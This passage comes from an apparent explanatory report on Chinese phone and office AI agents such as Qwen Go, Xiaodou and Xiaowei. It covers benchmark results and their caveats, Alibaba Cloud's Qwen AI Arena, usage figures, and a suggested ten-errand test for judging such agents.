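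Zhou and colleagues examined every failed run by Qwen3.7-Plus on live phones. About 52% of the failures came from features that simulated apps mostly lack. For example, the model mistook grey hint text in a search box for text the user had typed and kept trying to delete it. It also followed advertisements away from the task and spun a date wheel past the right day in one direction and then the other. Another 40% came from weaknesses that would matter in any environment, such as repeating an action that had no effect or failing to track which parts of the task were done.

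The 92.2% for live phones needs some qualification:

- **Blocked runs.** The team leaves out runs that failed because of a login puzzle, an expired session or a network fault. If ten errands in 100 stop that way and the agent completes 83 of the other 90, the score is 92%, but the user got 83 errands done.
- **Judging.** Real apps don't let researchers look in their databases, so five AI judges review the screenshots and vote. They agreed with human experts on 92.8% of 666 runs. Their error rate of about 7% is twice the gap between Qwen-UI-Agent and ByteDance's model.
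- **Choice of tasks.** The test avoids tasks that depend on a particular past order, shopping basket or bank card, because nobody could restore those reliably for the next run. This rules out both of Qwen Go's best-known successes, the refund on the wok and the claim for the late flight.

The first and third are hard to avoid in a repeatable test. They also make a score of 92% weak evidence about refund claims.

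Other tests make different compromises. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), from Xiaomi and two universities, has 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps, a reset mechanism, and a set of tasks that measures how agents cope with interruptions. The researchers tested 12 agents and found that they fell well short of what real use requires. For *APPSim-Bench* (2026), researchers asked 15 volunteers what they do on their phones, then built imitations of nine Chinese and eight English apps for 557 tasks.

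Most of these tests also give the agent a complete instruction at the start. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) points out that this measures whether an agent can carry out a task but not whether it understands the particular user, and its own test adds personal preferences and unprompted help. This matters a great deal for Xiaodou, whose most conspicuous mistake was a well-written reminder about a project its user had already finished.

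Zhou and colleagues report that Qwen-UI-Agent completed 73.6% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of working imitation websites. On OSWorld-v2, which has longer tasks on a desktop computer, it completed only 13.9%, the second-best result. An agent with a cloud computer can attempt such tasks, but users should expect to check its work.

### Alibaba Cloud's Qwen AI Arena

In August 2026 Alibaba Cloud launched Qwen AI Arena, a contest in which developers submit agents. According to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud Launches Qwen AI Arena for Real-World Agent Testing* (2026), Alibaba Cloud bases the tasks on real business situations and supplies models, a place to run the agents and the tools for evaluating them.

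In the first contest, an agent has to create product listings for American, South Korean and Brazilian shoppers, with pictures, video and text in three languages. Automated tests score all the entries, and experts then review the best 30. The announcement doesn't identify the experts or their employers.

The arena is of little help in choosing a personal agent. Its first task is a job for a seller and does not involve private accounts or payments. Alibaba Cloud, the host, also sells the models that entrants can use. The arena could become more useful if Alibaba Cloud named the reviewers, published the failures as well as the winners, and added a task such as claiming a refund.

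### No comparison of the three products

Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of Qwen Go, Xiaodou and Xiaowei. The tests above score models, mostly in a standard set-up, while each product adds its own memory, permissions and connections to services. Neither GMA nor MobileWorld-Real includes WeLM, the model that Xiaowei mainly runs on.

The available tests are hands-on reviews, each of one product and with tasks the reviewer chose. They can show that a function works. On 28 October, a Beijing News reporter asked Qwen Go for a reminder to take vitamin D every morning at eight. Qwen Go asked about the dose and how long to continue, set the reminder, read the settings back, and explained that it would start the next day because eight o'clock had passed. The exchange took less than a minute. Qwen Go did well on all four conditions, but the errand was easy and happened entirely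 inside one app.

The office agents have been compared more fairly. DoNews' *WorkBuddy、豆包、千问、Kimi横评* tested four of them with the same instruction and the same 4,510 records of drinks shops, which listed each shop again every month. Qwen Office counted three airport shops as 27 because they appeared in nine monthly lists. Only Tencent's WorkBuddy detected that the September list contained duplicates. The reviewer could catch these errors because the task had a right answer. A comparison of personal agents would also need a task with a right answer, which is harder to arrange when the result depends on what an airline agrees to pay.

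### How many people use them

Tencent gave its first user figure for Xiaowei on 18 November, when Zhang Jun, its head of public relations, said it had 30 million daily active users (凤凰网, *腾讯张军谈Q3财报*, 2026). In June, a blogger had estimated that about a million people were in the test, most of them mini program developers (财经故事荟, *腾讯不当“AI老登”，微信Agent能否炸场？*, 2026).

WeChat and its international version had 1.449 billion monthly active accounts at the end of September, according to 第一财经's *腾讯微信及WeChat合并月活账户数同比增长2%* (2026). Xiaowei's daily users equal about 2% of that, but the comparison is rough because it divides a daily count by a monthly one, and one person can have several accounts. It also doesn't show how popular Xiaowei is among people who can use it. Its daily users would be half of those with access if Tencent has given it to 60 million people, but only a tenth if it has given it to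 300 million.

卫夕指北 says the 30 million are daily users who interact with Xiaowei, and that people can now reach it from more than 30 places in WeChat. The figure may therefore count someone who taps for an article summary the same as someone who orders lunch. According to 东方财富网, Martin Lau said each daily user was interacting with Xiaowei more, but he gave no figure for completed errands.

The figures for rival products count different things:

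| Product | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaowei | 30 million a day, November | People who interacted with it during a limited test |
| Doubao app | 419 million a month, September | Everyone who used the app, before Xiaodou opened |
| Qwen app | 158 million a month, September | Everyone who used the app, before Qwen Go appeared |
| Muse | Over 10 million, October | People in the US and Canada who had finished setting it up |
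| Lingguang 2.0, from Ant | Over 2 million in six days, October | Downloads |

The Doubao and Qwen figures come from QuestMobile, as relayed by 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*. In its ranking for the first half of the year, reported in 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), Doubao had 382 million monthly users and Qwen 167 million. Doubao was growing and Qwen had slipped slightly before either company released its agent. (The same ranking gives WeChat 1.154 billion monthly users, about 300 million below Tencent's own count of accounts, so figures from the two sources don't mix well.)

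QuestMobile also found that the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times in September, and the average Qwen user fewer than 20 times, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). This gives ByteDance more chances to introduce people to Xiaodou. But visits would be a poor measure of how well the agent works, because a user might return often to correct a bad agent and only once to a good one that watches a price for a month and sends a single message.

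Meta has disclosed figures that come closer to measuring completed tasks. The Beijing News reports that, on Meta's October earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it every day. More than a quarter had placed an order in the chat, and the average order was over 200 dollars. That means at least 2.5 million people had ordered something through Muse. The figures don't show how many of them received the right item or how many returned it.

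None of the three Chinese companies seems to have published an equivalent for its agent, or the share of new users who return after a week or a month. There also seems to be no survey of Qwen Go, Xiaodou or Xiaowei users that shows what they ask for and how often they have to finish the job themselves. Tencent could probably work out much of this from its records of mini program orders, which show whether the customer paid and whether the shop refunded the money.

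### A test with ten errands

A reader with access to one of these agents can learn more about it from ten planned errands than from the launch videos. It is best to choose the errands and write down the right answers first, so that a lucky success doesn't change the rules. A possible set:

| Errand | Counts as a success if |
|---|---|
| Set a daily reminder with an end date | The time and both dates are right |
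| Prepare a drink order with less ice, under 25 yuan | The basket is right and the agent stops before payment |
| Find the lowest total price for a named product | It includes delivery, and a search by hand finds nothing cheaper in the same shops |
| Check last month's orders for price refunds | It finds every order that qualifies and no others |
| Find a direct train on a given date, under a set price | The train meets every condition and still has seats |
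| Ask a restaurant by phone whether it has a table for two | The answer matches what the restaurant says later |
| Find out where a parcel is | The answer matches the courier's own page |
| Summarise a long document and draft a reply | The facts are right and the agent sends nothing |
| Book a table for Friday, without saying for how many | The agent asks before booking |
| Book a sports court on a day when the hall is closed | The agent reports that it can't |

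The last two tasks matter because an agent that always produces something will look good on the other eight. GMA includes similar ones for the same reason.

Every errand should have the same limits, for example 30 minutes, no payment and no message without approval. The tester notes the time spent giving instructions and waiting, and records every intervention, preferably separating approvals that the product requires, such as a login, from corrections and from steps the tester had to take over. The tester should then check the result in the shop's or courier's own app, not in the agent's report. An errand fails if the agent makes an unapproved purchase or sends an unapproved message, even if the result is what the tester wanted.

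Ten errands are enough to identify a bad agent but too few to show that an agent is reliable, because one that succeeds 74% of the time would still get all ten right in about one test out of 20. To compare two agents, the tester should give both the same errands in the same words on the same day, since prices, seats and restaurant staff change. If one gets seven right and the other eight, the record of interventions will probably be a better guide than the score.
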